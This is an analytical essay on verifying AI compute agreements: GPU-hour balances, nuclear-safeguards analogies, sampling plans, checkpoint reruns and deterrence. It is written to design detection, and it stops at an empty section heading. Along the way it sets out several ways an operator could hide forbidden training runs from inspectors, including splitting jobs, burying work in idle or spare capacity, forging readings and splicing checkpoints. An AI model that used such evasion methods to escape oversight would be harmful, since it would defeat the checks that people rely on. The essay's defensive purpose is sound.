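Data-center inspectors have less lasting physical evidence to work with than nuclear inspectors do. An operator cannot edit the americium in a plutonium sample as it can edit a log, and Blix estimated that each kilogram of separated plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. A training run leaves heat, which disperses, and files, which the operator can delete. An inspector who compares a site's logs only with other logs from the same site is checking one set of the operator's claims against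 another. In North Korea, inspectors took their own samples and found that the country's declaration was false. The nearest equivalent in a data center is probably an independent measurement of electrical power.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) bases its finding of non-compliance on North Korea's refusal to give inspectors the information and access they had requested, so the IAEA did not have to prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium. An AI agreement could likewise make it a violation to refuse access or to leave a serious contradiction unexplained. Otherwise, an operator that had broken the limit would do better to destroy its records than to keep them.

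## Accounting for every hour of chip time

An operator who leaves a job out of the records still has to explain what the accelerators were doing at the time. The example site has 100,000 of them, so a fortnight of 336 hours gives it 33.6 million GPU-hours to account for. An inspector can set that total against the records:

installed accelerators × hours = recorded jobs + idle time + repair time + unexplained remainder.

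The figures below are invented, but they show how one fortnight's account might look.

| Term | GPU-hours | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 33,600,000 | 100% | Count of chips by serial number; delivery and removal dates |
| Recorded jobs | 30,240,000 | 90% | Scheduler's database |
| Idle time | 1,680,000 | 5% | Telemetry |
| Repair time | 1,008,000 | 3% | Outage records and repair tickets |
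| Unexplained remainder | 672,000 | 2% | None |

The unaccounted-for 2 percent of chip time is what 2,000 accelerators would use in two weeks. At the site's usual rate, they would perform 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, just under the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training. Even a gap this small is therefore enough for about the largest training run the treaty would allow.

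Slurm's reporting command, sreport, divides a cluster's time into allocated, idle and down. It never shows a remainder, because Slurm counts any working machine without a job as idle. If someone started a training program outside the scheduler, its hours would appear as idle time and the total would still add up. The balance is informative only if the idle figure comes from another source, such as telemetry, and preferably from equipment that the operator does not control.

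### Where the errors come in

Installed capacity is the easiest term to measure, but it changes as chips are added and removed. If 5,000 new accelerators start work on the eighth day of the fortnight, they add 840,000 GPU-hours, and each day of error in the operator's record of their arrival shifts the total by 120,000. The count also has to be complete. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors need to verify a company's stock of chips as well as its use of them, since the obvious way to cheat is to do forbidden work on chips nobody is watching.

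For each recorded job, the inspector multiplies the number of accelerators by the hours the job ran within the period, then adds up the results. Missing records increase the number of hours left unexplained. In an account for March, an inspector who overlooked the first record of the hypothetical job 481207 would have an extra 157,000 GPU-hours to explain. Overcounting is more dangerous because it can hide a real gap elsewhere. This can happen when several jobs share one accelerator and the inspector credits each with the whole chip.

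Jobs also hold accelerators that they do not use. Suppose a tenant reserves 1,000 accelerators for the fortnight but runs its program on 800. The scheduler lists all 336,000 GPU-hours under the tenant's job, so 67,200 of them could go to other work without leaving a remainder in the accounting. This could be common, given that more than half the job records Zhang and Liao analysed were for jobs that received GPUs but never became ready to run. An inspector can use telemetry to split the hours of recorded jobs into busy and inactive. The agreement would need to say how long a chip must be inactive before its time counts as idle, because chips in a healthy training job often pause to wait for data.

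Spare machines make idle time hard to judge. Operators keep some of them switched on so that a replacement can join a large job within minutes of a failure. If spares make up 2 percent of the example site, they account for 672,000 GPU-hours a fortnight, as much as the whole remainder in the table. Operators may also have good reasons to leave newly installed racks unused for weeks. Because there is already an honest explanation for idle hours on spares and new racks, they are a good place to hide work.

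Most errors in recording repair time come from careless counting. One broken accelerator usually takes its whole machine out of service, so eight accelerators become unavailable. If 100 machines each spend the fortnight in repair with one broken chip, the correct entry is 268,800 GPU-hours. An inspector who counted only the broken chips would enter 33,600 and leave 235,200 unexplained. Full-load tests after a repair also look like work with no scheduled job in the telemetry.

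Sites with several chip types need a separate balance for each. If half the accelerators were four times as fast as the rest, a remainder of 672,000 GPU-hours would represent four times as much computation on the fast chips as on the slow ones. The inspector can convert the hours to a common unit afterwards, but the conversion ratio depends on the workload. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. The first can perform 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and the second can perform 200 of A or 100 of B in the same time. An operator could claim to have run A on the first server and B on the second, for a total of 200 operations, while actually running the reverse, for a total of 400, and so hide half of the operations. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to declare a combination that is at least close to efficient, which would rule out the slower one.

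### How nuclear inspectors use a plant's books

Baker and colleagues chose to count chip use after comparing chips with other inputs to AI: data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water. They wanted an input with few other uses and a large physical footprint, so that inspectors could follow it without prying into unrelated activities. High-end AI chips do well on both criteria. Algorithms for large-scale AI are about as specialized, but they fit on a disk. Generating electricity requires power plants, but electricity also supplies homes and factories. Some data centers use very little water.

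Nuclear safeguards have long used this method. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, plants keep two kinds of records. Operating records cover what staff did and measured, including tank calibrations, samples and laboratory results. Accounting records list how much nuclear material each area of the plant held, received and sent out. The state uses these records to prepare its reports to the IAEA. Inspectors check the reports against the accounting records, trace accounting entries back to operating records and shipping papers, and measure some of the material themselves.

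A material balance combines the figures. Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60. It should have 80 left. If staff measure 79.2, the missing 0.8 kilograms is "material unaccounted for", and the inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain it.

In a data center, the operator's declaration would correspond to the state's report, and the scheduler's database to the accounting records. Telemetry, machine logs and repair tickets would be the operating records. An inspector at the example site could check that the declared 30.24 million GPU-hours match the database total, then trace some jobs to the logs of the machines that ran them.

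The last step, measuring the material, has no good equivalent for chip time. Plutonium stays in the plant, so inspectors can weigh it again. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by having a facility's entire stock remeasured, which takes time and money but can settle the question. Inspectors can't remeasure last month's chip time. A hidden training run also leaves every chip in place, whereas a thief has to take plutonium out of the building.

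An inspector with a reliable count of the chips knows the total available chip-hours almost exactly, because each chip supplies exactly 24 hours a day and nobody can store those hours or bring in extra ones from outside. This is an advantage over nuclear accounting, where a plant has to measure the material that enters it, with some error each time. Nearly all of the uncertainty in compute accounting concerns how the operator used the hours.

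### When a job takes longer than it should

The balance can add up and still hide a training run. Suppose the operator declares a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP that held 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, and the database shows all 720,000 GPU-hours assigned to a recorded job. At the site's usual rate, the run needs only about 347,000 GPU-hours. The operator could have finished it in about half the time and used the other 373,000 GPU-hours, enough for 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, for something else under the same job entry.

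Heim and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much computation a customer used. Baker and colleagues use it to mean an inspector's check that declared work accounts for nearly all the computation the chips could have done. They describe three ways to do this check.

The simplest is to assume that declared work ran efficiently and to credit the operator only with the hours that an efficient run would need:

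hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization).

The inspector has to verify the declared operations separately, for example by repeating small parts of the run. Counting the hours the chips were active is comparatively easy, and Baker and colleagues think electricity meters on each server, protected by cameras and tamper-evident packaging, could do it without much new research.

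Utilization is the weak point, since Baker and colleagues put its range at below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. Even small errors matter. If the inspector assumes 40 percent at the example site and the operator's engineers secretly reach 45, the declared work needs only 89 percent of the hours, which leaves the operator 3.7 million GPU-hours a fortnight for other work. To keep the error in hours below 6 percent, the inspector would have to know the best achievable utilization to within about two and a half percentage points, but utilization in the SAKURAONE benchmark alone varied by five points.

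Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector assume a high figure, so that an operator gains nothing from hidden improvements. This disadvantages honest operators with less skilled engineers. An operator that reached 40 percent when the inspector assumed 45 could not account for 11 percent of its hours, even though it had done nothing wrong. They suggest giving such operators technical help, or basing the assumption on what good engineers achieve in practice rather than on a theoretical maximum.

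Chip time spent serving customers is probably harder to assess than training. A company that wants its chatbot to answer quickly may run its chips well below the most efficient rate, and it needs spare capacity for busy hours. Both are legitimate reasons to use more hours than a calculation based on efficient use would allow. Baker and colleagues mention that inspectors might confirm from the customers' side that answers arrive quickly, but this would not show how many accelerators that speed required.

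The second method estimates the total number of operations from physical measurements and compares it with the declared total, allowing for repeated calculations. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so the comparison is easier than it is for training. An agreement could cap repetition, though this would reduce efficiency somewhat.

In the third method, the inspector checks whether each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic fits the work the operator declared for it. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to run a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the expected pattern. They leave this as an open research problem.

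All three methods monitor the chips from outside, and Baker and colleagues expect considerable error even when the methods work well. They think such methods suit agreements under which a small undeclared share of computation is not a major concern. A small share is more likely to be acceptable in an agreement's early years, because developers need less computation over time to reach a given capability.

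### A fortnightly account for AI companies

Larsen and Dean apply the same idea to whole companies. In November 2026 they proposed slowing AI development through audited disclosures and a shift of computing power away from research that makes models more capable.

The company's log would cover all the computation the company uses. For each workload, it would list the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, plus other fields that depend on the kind of work.

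| Workload | User field | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner | Code and data sets; links to the workloads and AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
| External inference (serving customers) | API key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | API key | As for external inference, plus a link to any AI research jobs it launched |
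| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript, links to the workloads it monitors |

An auditor could learn more from the links than from ordinary job records. AI agents now start many jobs themselves, and the auditor could follow the links from an agent to the training run it launched. The transcripts would have gaps, because the company would not log them for customers whose contracts forbid it to keep data.

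The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and AI classifiers and people would sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities. Larsen and Dean count work as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a fuller definition. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They would largely ignore activities that use little computation, and they would narrow the "non-capabilities" category if it proved too hard to distinguish from capabilities work.

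The company would also estimate its idle time, which Larsen and Dean define as computing power that is switched off or not in use, including spare machines, downtime and new racks. Their idle category therefore combines the idle and repair terms of the GPU-hour balance. Their illustrations show a company before and after it slows down.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
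| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The table has no row for unexplained hours. At the example site, a 7 percent idle share would be 2.4 million GPU-hours every two weeks, in which the chips could perform 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditor who accepted the company's own estimate of idle time could miss three runs at the draft treaty's limit in that period.

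Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the account every two weeks. Each disclosure would give the shares, explain the method, state the conversion ratios between chip types, and describe some randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. It would also list possible mistakes and discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, with an estimated error rate. That list is the closest thing in the proposal to the unexplained remainder, and an inspector would probably want to read it first.

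The company would first publish the account as part of its safety framework under California's SB 53. Larsen and Dean want the account moved as soon as possible to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reporting. They expect a chief executive who could face penalties for a false figure to order thorough internal checks. A third-party auditor would then verify the disclosure. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), suggests giving auditors about as much access as a privileged employee has.

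Larsen and Dean judge the basic version of their scheme "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Executives could lie, or staff could conspire without telling them. Larsen and Dean worry most about two tactics that don't require an outright lie: classifying capabilities work as something else and using computation outside the company.

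Computation done by another firm would not appear in the company's balance, so the company's own hours would still add up. AI Futures Project describes how such a firm could generate training data, or run and grade a model's practice attempts, and send back the results. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on their customers' traffic.

### A six percent error

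Larsen and Dean believe that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure to cheat. This figure is their estimate for a new proposal, not an audit result, and they say elsewhere that they are not very confident in any given detail.

The error differs from the unexplained remainder. An inspector can see the remainder and ask about it, while the error includes hours that the operator has put under the wrong heading without the auditor noticing. If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's computation, then at the example site it comes to

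0.06 × 33.6 million ≈ 2 million GPU-hours a fortnight, or 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP over a year of 26 fortnights, equivalent to 6,000 accelerators working on undeclared projects all year.

Whether a 6-point error is tolerable depends on the rule. It may be acceptable for a policy meant to slow a company down. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of computation that advances capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent. If the true figure were 26 percent, the company would still have cut that share by more than half. They also discuss a 15 percent cap, which they roughly estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress, by a year. With a 6-point error, a company could do 40 percent more capabilities work than the cap allows, and the delay would presumably be shorter.

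The stricter allocation in AI Futures Project's August proposal would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computation to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities. If a company used another 6 percent for capabilities without being detected, it would more than double that share.

The margin is much too wide to enforce a ban on individual training runs. The hidden hours at this one site would be enough for nearly three runs every fortnight, or 75 a year, at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. They would also be enough for seven runs a year at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold that Anthropic recommends. At 10^26 FLOP, the site could complete only three-quarters of a run in a year, but a company with ten such sites could complete seven. A fixed percentage margin lets companies hide more computation as they grow,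 while the amount needed to train a dangerous model tends to fall.

If the 6 percent refers only to the capabilities share, and that share is capped at 15 percent, the error would fall to 0.9 percent of all computation, or about 300,000 GPU-hours a fortnight at the example site. That is 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the draft treaty's limit, but it would add up to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP over a year.

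Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore supplement accounting with seals, cameras and measurements taken while the plant is running.

How the missing hours are distributed also matters. Six percent could mean 86 minutes a day on every accelerator in the building, scattered in gaps between jobs, or it could mean 6,000 neighbouring accelerators that are never accounted for. The second pattern is far more worrying because a large training run needs many well-connected chips at the same time. An operator could still use scattered gaps for small experiments or for the inference part of reinforcement learning, but training a large model in them would be awkward.

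Honest errors should also partly cancel out. If each fortnight's error were random and independent, with a typical size of 6 percent, the yearly total would typically be off by only about 1.2 percent. An operator who is hiding work will always err in the same direction, so the errors will add up. An honest operator whose method consistently overstates idle time will show the same pattern, but an inspector can find and correct a faulty method. To detect errors that add up, nuclear accountants track the running total of unaccounted material from one balance to the next, and inspectors could do the same with GPU-hours.

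An agreement could specify in advance that all unexplained hours count as capabilities research, following Westover and Sheffield's principle. Under a 15 percent cap on such research, a company that could not explain 2 percent of its hours could then declare only 13 percent, so it would have a reason to keep better records. This rule would not help with hours that the company had successfully disguised. For repeated small discrepancies, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and moving on to focused investigations. They would also allow partial penalties, to prevent an operator from building up to a serious violation through many ambiguous ones.

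## Choosing which records and machines to check

A balance of GPU-hours can show that hours are missing but not which machines they were used on, and it still adds up when an operator enters a forbidden run under a false description. To find either kind of cheating, an inspector has to compare individual records with individual machines. The example site had 72 million GPU-hours in September alone, so the inspector can examine only a sample. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors have long drawn such samples, and their methods should carry over to job records fairly well, although no one has tried them in an AI inspection.

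### From the record to the machine, and back

The inspector can start from a record and check that the work took place. For job 481207, the inspector would search its 128 machines for the traces the job should have left, such as launch messages, hours of high activity and checkpoints. If the traces are missing or show a different kind of work, the record is false. Auditors call this a test of "occurrence". The PCAOB, the board that regulates the auditors of American public companies, defines occurrence as whether recorded transactions took place during a given period.

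In the other direction, the inspector starts from the machine, picks an accelerator and an hour at random, say the third accelerator in machine gpu0140 between 02:00 and 03:00 on September 14, and asks the operator for the record that covers them. The record should show a job, an idle period or a repair. If telemetry shows that the chip was busy and no record explains why, the records are incomplete.

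In its guide *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, recommends checking government databases in the same two directions. Auditors trace from source documents to the database to find missing entries, and from the database back to the documents to find false ones. PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, requires an auditor who suspects omissions to sample from a source that would include the omitted items. Shipping documents, for example, can reveal sales that a company never recorded.

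Suppose the operator has deleted the entry for the forbidden September run, which held 1,000 accelerators for 30 days. The inspector could verify every job left in the database and find them all genuine, because the deleted job is no longer among them. But the accelerators it ran on are still in the building, and the run accounts for one in every hundred accelerator-hours in September.

Like the GPU-hour balance, this test needs a complete list of accelerators, so the inspector should read some serial numbers on the data center floor and check that they are in the list. The operator may also give the inspector a false record claiming that gpu0140 was running a tenant's job. To catch this, the inspector has to test the tenant's record in the first direction.

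### How many checks are enough

Let f be the fraction of GPU-hours in violation. One random check misses the violation with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one violating hour is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

The September run used 720,000 of the site's 72 million GPU-hours, so f is 1 percent. With 299 checks, the chance of missing it is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent. To have the same chance of finding a violation that used 0.1 percent of the GPU-hours, the inspector would need about 3,000 checks.

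These figures assume that the inspector recognizes every violation they check. If they have only a 50% chance of recognizing each one, f becomes f × 0.5, and the first figure doubles to 598. The formula also assumes that each failure to recognize a violation is independent of the others. If the operator has forged idle readings for all 125 machines, every check fails for the same reason, so extra checks don't help and the inspector needs a different source of evidence. The PCAOB counts this kind of error as a separate part of audit risk.

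The formula does not include the site's size, but a run of fixed size is a smaller fraction of a bigger site or a longer period. The table shows how many checks the inspector would need to cover a full year at the example site.

| Size of one hidden run | Share of the year's GPU-hours | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9% | 37 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.79% | 377 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.079% | 3,778 |

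If each check takes half an hour, the checks in the last row would take one inspector about a year. That is affordable for a site that cost billions of dollars to build, though software would have to do most of the retrieval.

Nuclear inspectors sometimes accept a chance of detection below 95 percent. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training guide, gives targets of 90 percent for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50 percent for less dangerous material, and 20 percent for checking the seals on that less dangerous material. In one example, a power plant holds 100 fuel assemblies with an average of 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235 each. The IAEA treats 75 kilograms in this form as the amount that matters, and to steal that much, a thief would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies. Measuring five assemblies at random is enough for a 50 percent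 chance of finding a dummy.

The AI equivalent of those 75 kilograms would be the smallest run that the agreement forbids. (Nuclear inspectors do not measure the same item twice, which changes the arithmetic slightly. The IAEA uses an approximate formula, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that an exact one would save at most three measurements.)

Inspectors can easily claim too much from a clean sample. NAPPO, the North American plant-health organization, warns its inspectors that sampling can never prove a pest is absent, only that infestation is probably below some level. After 299 clean checks, the data-center inspector can say with 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of September's hours were in violation. At this site, 1 percent of those hours is still enough for a run just over the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

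### Drawing jobs or drawing hours

When an inspector starts from records, picking jobs at random is a very poor way to find large training runs. If the example site ran as many jobs per accelerator as Acme's Kalos cluster did in 2023, it would have recorded about 140,000 jobs in September. If one of them was the forbidden run, which the operator has described as a customer's chatbot, a random sample of 299 jobs would have about a 0.2 percent chance of including it. Most of the other jobs in the sample would be short tests.

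The inspector can instead imagine all the jobs laid end to end, each as long as its GPU-hours, and pick random points along the line. If recorded jobs fill 90 percent of the site's available GPU-hours, the forbidden run covers 1.1 percent of the line. The same number of draws then has about a 96 percent chance of including it. The inspector has no more jobs to check, and may well have fewer, because several points will often land on the same big job.

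Larsen and Dean would use this method to choose which non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, a company describes in each disclosure. If a mislabelled project used a tenth of the non-capabilities computation, 30 draws would have a 96 percent chance of including it. If it used a hundredth, the chance would be 26 percent. Even if the project were included, readers of the disclosure would still have to notice that its description was wrong.

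The inspector can check all of the biggest jobs instead of sampling them. PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, such as one that could by itself exceed the error they are willing to tolerate. At the example site, a job of less than 139,000 GPU-hours cannot reach 10^24 FLOP even if the chips run at their peak 8-bit speed. At most 466 jobs above that size could fit within the hours recorded for September, so the inspector could check them all and sample randomly from the rest.

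A developer can respond by splitting the run into small jobs. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation "compute structuring". If the September run were split into 1,000 jobs of 720 GPU-hours each, none would be large enough for the full examination. Sampling by GPU-hours would still select about three of them, because splitting a run doesn't change its total GPU-hours, but each would look like a harmless small job. For every job in the sample, the inspector should therefore also check whether neighbouring jobs belong to the same run.

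### Spreading the checks

Auditors often divide items into groups, called strata, and sample each group separately. At a data center, the natural groups are customer accounts, clusters and time periods. Without this grouping, a random sample may happen to include nothing from a small customer or a particular week.

Strata also let the inspector concentrate on the most likely hiding places. Suppose the site has just installed 2,000 accelerators in a new hall and says they have been idle all month, but half of them were training a model. A sample of 299 checks across the whole site would put about six in the new hall. Five checks in that hall would find the work 97 percent of the time, because half of the hall's hours are in violation.

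The same reasoning applies to all the time with no recorded job. If those hours make up 10 percent of the month and include the deleted September run, the run takes up a tenth of them and 29 checks are enough. An operator who expected this would assign the run's hours to another job instead of leaving them blank. The inspector should therefore also check some hours with recorded jobs, and the operator should not know how the checks are divided.

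The formula also fails when the checks are likely to give the same result. An inspector who has opened one machine's logs can easily read the whole month, which covers 5,760 GPU-hours. Most of those hours add little information, though, because a forbidden run that used the machine at all probably used it for days. The table compares three plans against two runs of about 10^24 FLOP, assuming that the inspector recognizes every violation.

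| Plan | GPU-hours examined | 1,000 accelerators for 30 days | Whole site for seven hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random machine for the whole month | 5,760 | 1% | 100% |
| All machines for one random hour | 100,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 299 random accelerators, each at a random hour | 299 | 95% | 95% |

An inspector who used the first two plans together would catch both of these runs. But a developer who knew this could use 10,000 accelerators for about 70 hours, and the two plans would find that run only 19 percent of the time. The scattered sample would still find it 95 percent of the time, because its chance of finding a run depends only on the run's total accelerator-hours. The scattered sample takes more effort, since every check involves a different machine and a different part of the logs.

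### An inspection from start to finish

On arrival, the inspectors ask the operator to suspend automatic purges and log rotation. They then watch staff copy the job database, its archives, the machine logs, the telemetry and the configuration files. The copies stay on the premises under both sides' seals. If the operator handed over commitments to its records in earlier months, the inspectors can also check that the copies match them.

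Computers can test every record in the copy, so inspectors don't need to sample at this stage. GAO suggests comparing the number of records with the organization's own totals and looking for missing values, duplicates, invalid identifiers and dates in an impossible order. In a Slurm database, these tests would find jobs that ended before they started or that ran on machines the site does not have.

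The inspectors draw the sample only after the freeze. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator who learns which work is in the sample while that work is still running can change its behavior in response. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that follows the same order, recording everything first and auditing random parts of it later.

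The operator also needs to know that the draw is fair, because an inspector could target its most secret project and claim that the choice was random. One solution is for each side to seal a secret number before either reveals theirs. A program that both have examined then uses the sum of the two numbers to choose which accelerators, hours and jobs to check. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other's number is random.

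The operator has to produce the supporting evidence for each item drawn within a short time, perhaps a few hours, which leaves little time to fabricate a consistent set of records. For the accelerator in gpu0140, the evidence would be the job record, the machine's log, the telemetry for the hour and the program's output file.

Some evidence will be missing for ordinary reasons. Under PCAOB's standard, the auditor first asks whether the conclusion would change if all the missing items were wrong. If four of 299 checks have no evidence, counting them as violations gives an estimate of about 960,000 GPU-hours in violation that month, more than a forbidden run needs. The inspectors would then have to find other evidence for those four checks and ask why the original evidence was missing.

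Interviews come next, when the inspectors have specific questions. They might ask a technician what was wrong with gpu0140 on September 14, or a researcher what a sampled job was for. Baker and colleagues think staff who have agreed to lie may struggle to do so convincingly. Lying should be harder still if the inspectors question them separately about hours that nobody could have predicted would be chosen. To protect secrets, Baker and colleagues would limit questions to an agreed scope. They also suggest checking publication records and whether each person knows what someone in that role should know, because the operator might send impostors.

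For a few of the most important jobs, the inspectors can have part of the work repeated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which the operator reports enough about a workload for a data center trusted by both sides to rerun it. Ideally, that data center reveals only whether the results match. For a training run, the usual method is to pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random and retrain from the first to see whether it leads to the second. For inference, the trusted data center would rerun a random selection of the prompts.

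If the September run had saved a checkpoint every half hour, it would have left 1,440 such segments, each requiring 500 GPU-hours to repeat. Repeating fourteen of them would take 7,000 GPU-hours, or about three days on 100 accelerators of the same type. If the operator had invented most of the segments, those fourteen would almost certainly include a false one.

Repeating randomly chosen segments is unlikely to catch a forger who joins genuine pieces of different runs and presents them as one. Only the joins are false, and if there is just one, fourteen random segments would include it about 1 percent of the time. To find joins, Baker and colleagues recommend testing every segment with checks that need little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. They also warn about code that appears to train the model while copying in weights computed earlier, and about operators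 who claim to have run the same workload more often than they did. Matching results show that the declared program produces the declared output, but not that it ran for all the declared hours.

A rerun can also fail to match the original result when the operator reported the work honestly. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the answer to one prompt may depend on which others the chip processed with it. Baker and colleagues think these differences are fairly easy to remove for inference by recording the random seeds, keeping prompts in their original groups and using whole-number arithmetic. For training, inspectors may have to accept an approximate match. In some experiments, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

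Nuclear inspectors ration their expensive measurements in a similar way. In Geist's example of a plant with 200 items, inspectors get a 50 percent chance of detection from six quick measurements of whether the material is there, three that measure more carefully how much there is, and one laboratory analysis. A data-center inspection might likewise combine hundreds of log checks with a few dozen interviews and a handful of repeats.

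### When cheating pays

All of this would still leave some chance of missing a violation. That may be tolerable, because most cheats want to stay hidden. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call such a party a covert adversary, meaning one that will break the rules only if it expects to get away with it. Cankaya applies their argument to AI agreements between rival states. Cheating does not pay when

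chance of detection × penalty > gain.

Suppose a forbidden run is worth $100 million to a developer. To deter it, the penalty must exceed about $105 million if the chance of detection is 95 percent, $200 million if it is 50 percent, and $1 billion if it is 10 percent. A developer who needs four forbidden runs, each with a 50 percent chance of detection, has only about a 6 percent chance of completing all four undetected. Cankaya concludes that covert adversaries are far cheaper to defend against than open attackers, because random sampling has to catch them only once.

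The argument holds only if a government considering cheating fears the penalty. It might instead expect its rivals to argue for months and then do nothing. It might also think that a decisive lead in AI is worth any penalty, or plan to leave the agreement as soon as the run is finished. Better sampling affects such a government's decision only by giving the others earlier warning.

Cankaya himself raises the more practical problem of false alarms. A mismatch in the evidence looks the same whether it comes from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the inspector's software. Detection will deter much less if operators learn that inspectors accept "malfunction" as an excuse, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation.

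An honest organization can keep very inaccurate records. World Nuclear News' *NRC rapped over gun accounting* reports that auditors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once checked 48 of the agency's guns against its property database. The database listed 17 of them at headquarters, but the auditors found only two of those there. It also had the wrong serial number for 13 of the 48. The auditors eventually accounted for every gun.

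Even a much lower error rate makes a hidden run hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. Suppose 1 percent of checks at an honest site turn up something odd, such as a lost log or a wrong clock. A sample of 299 checks would then produce about three anomalies on average, compared with about six at a site hiding the September run. If the inspectors accused a site only when they found six or more anomalies, they would wrongly accuse an honest site in about 8 percent of inspections and miss the hidden run about 45 percent of the time. The 95 percent detection rate therefore applies only if the inspectors investigate each anomaly until they understand it.

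A large run is hard to pass off as a series of unrelated faults. If gpu0140 has a faulty clock, the machines beside it will probably have correct ones, but if it was part of a hidden run, many of the 124 other machines in the run will have the same unexplained activity on the same dates. Checking 20 neighbouring machines and a few nearby days will often show which explanation is right. Neighbours were a poor first sample because they are similar, but that similarity makes them useful for following up a suspicion.

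Inspectors can also be too forgiving. In 2004, some institutions licensed to hold nuclear material told the US Energy Department that they had less of it than the department's records showed. According to Government Executive's *IG* (2009), officials wrote off significant quantities instead of investigating. Correcting the database removed the discrepancy without establishing where the material was. A data-center inspector would make the same mistake by letting the operator change an odd job record before anyone has explained it.

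### Resolving an anomaly

Baker and colleagues recommend requests for clarification, which would ideally go through a standing commission of experts from both sides. Arms-control researchers have found such commissions useful. In a focused investigation, the inspectors could temporarily raise the sampling rate for the suspect cluster, account or team. If that did not settle the matter, they could have the tests reveal more than a yes or no, or have approved people read the operator's code. In an extreme case, they could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Shutting down the whole example site would cost $6 million a day at $2.50 per GPU-hour, so inspectors would need strong grounds.

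An innocent explanation should imply something that the inspectors can test. If the operator blames a crashed database for a missing job, other jobs from the same minutes should be missing too. If the explanation fails, the inspectors have to decide whether the cause was error or deception. PCAOB ordinarily requires auditors to reconsider more of their work after discovering fraud than after discovering an error, because someone who forged one record may have forged others.

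Some anomalies will remain unresolved. GAO allows auditors three verdicts on a set of data: reliable enough for the purpose, not reliable enough, or of undetermined reliability. The third applies when someone has deleted the original files or the auditors could not get access. An AI inspectorate would also need the third option, because otherwise it would have to clear a site it could not check or accuse the site without proof.

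Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure that reliably attributes each mismatch to error or malice. That is probably unrealistic when the operator controls most of the evidence. His other suggestion, to test the system beforehand and learn which false alarms are typical, is easier to follow. Trial inspections at volunteer sites could measure how often honestly kept records fail a check. Without that figure, an inspector who finds three anomalies in 299 checks cannot tell whether that is normal.

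## Checking records against electrical power

To resolve an anomaly, inspectors need evidence that the operator could not have edited. Electricity meter readings can provide it, because accelerators draw far more power when computing than when idle, and someone other than the operator can own the meter. The inspector uses the job records to predict how much energy the machines should have used, compares the prediction with the readings, and investigates any difference. Readings taken much more often can also show what kind of work is running, but few sites are likely to have kept them.

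### Predicting energy from a job list

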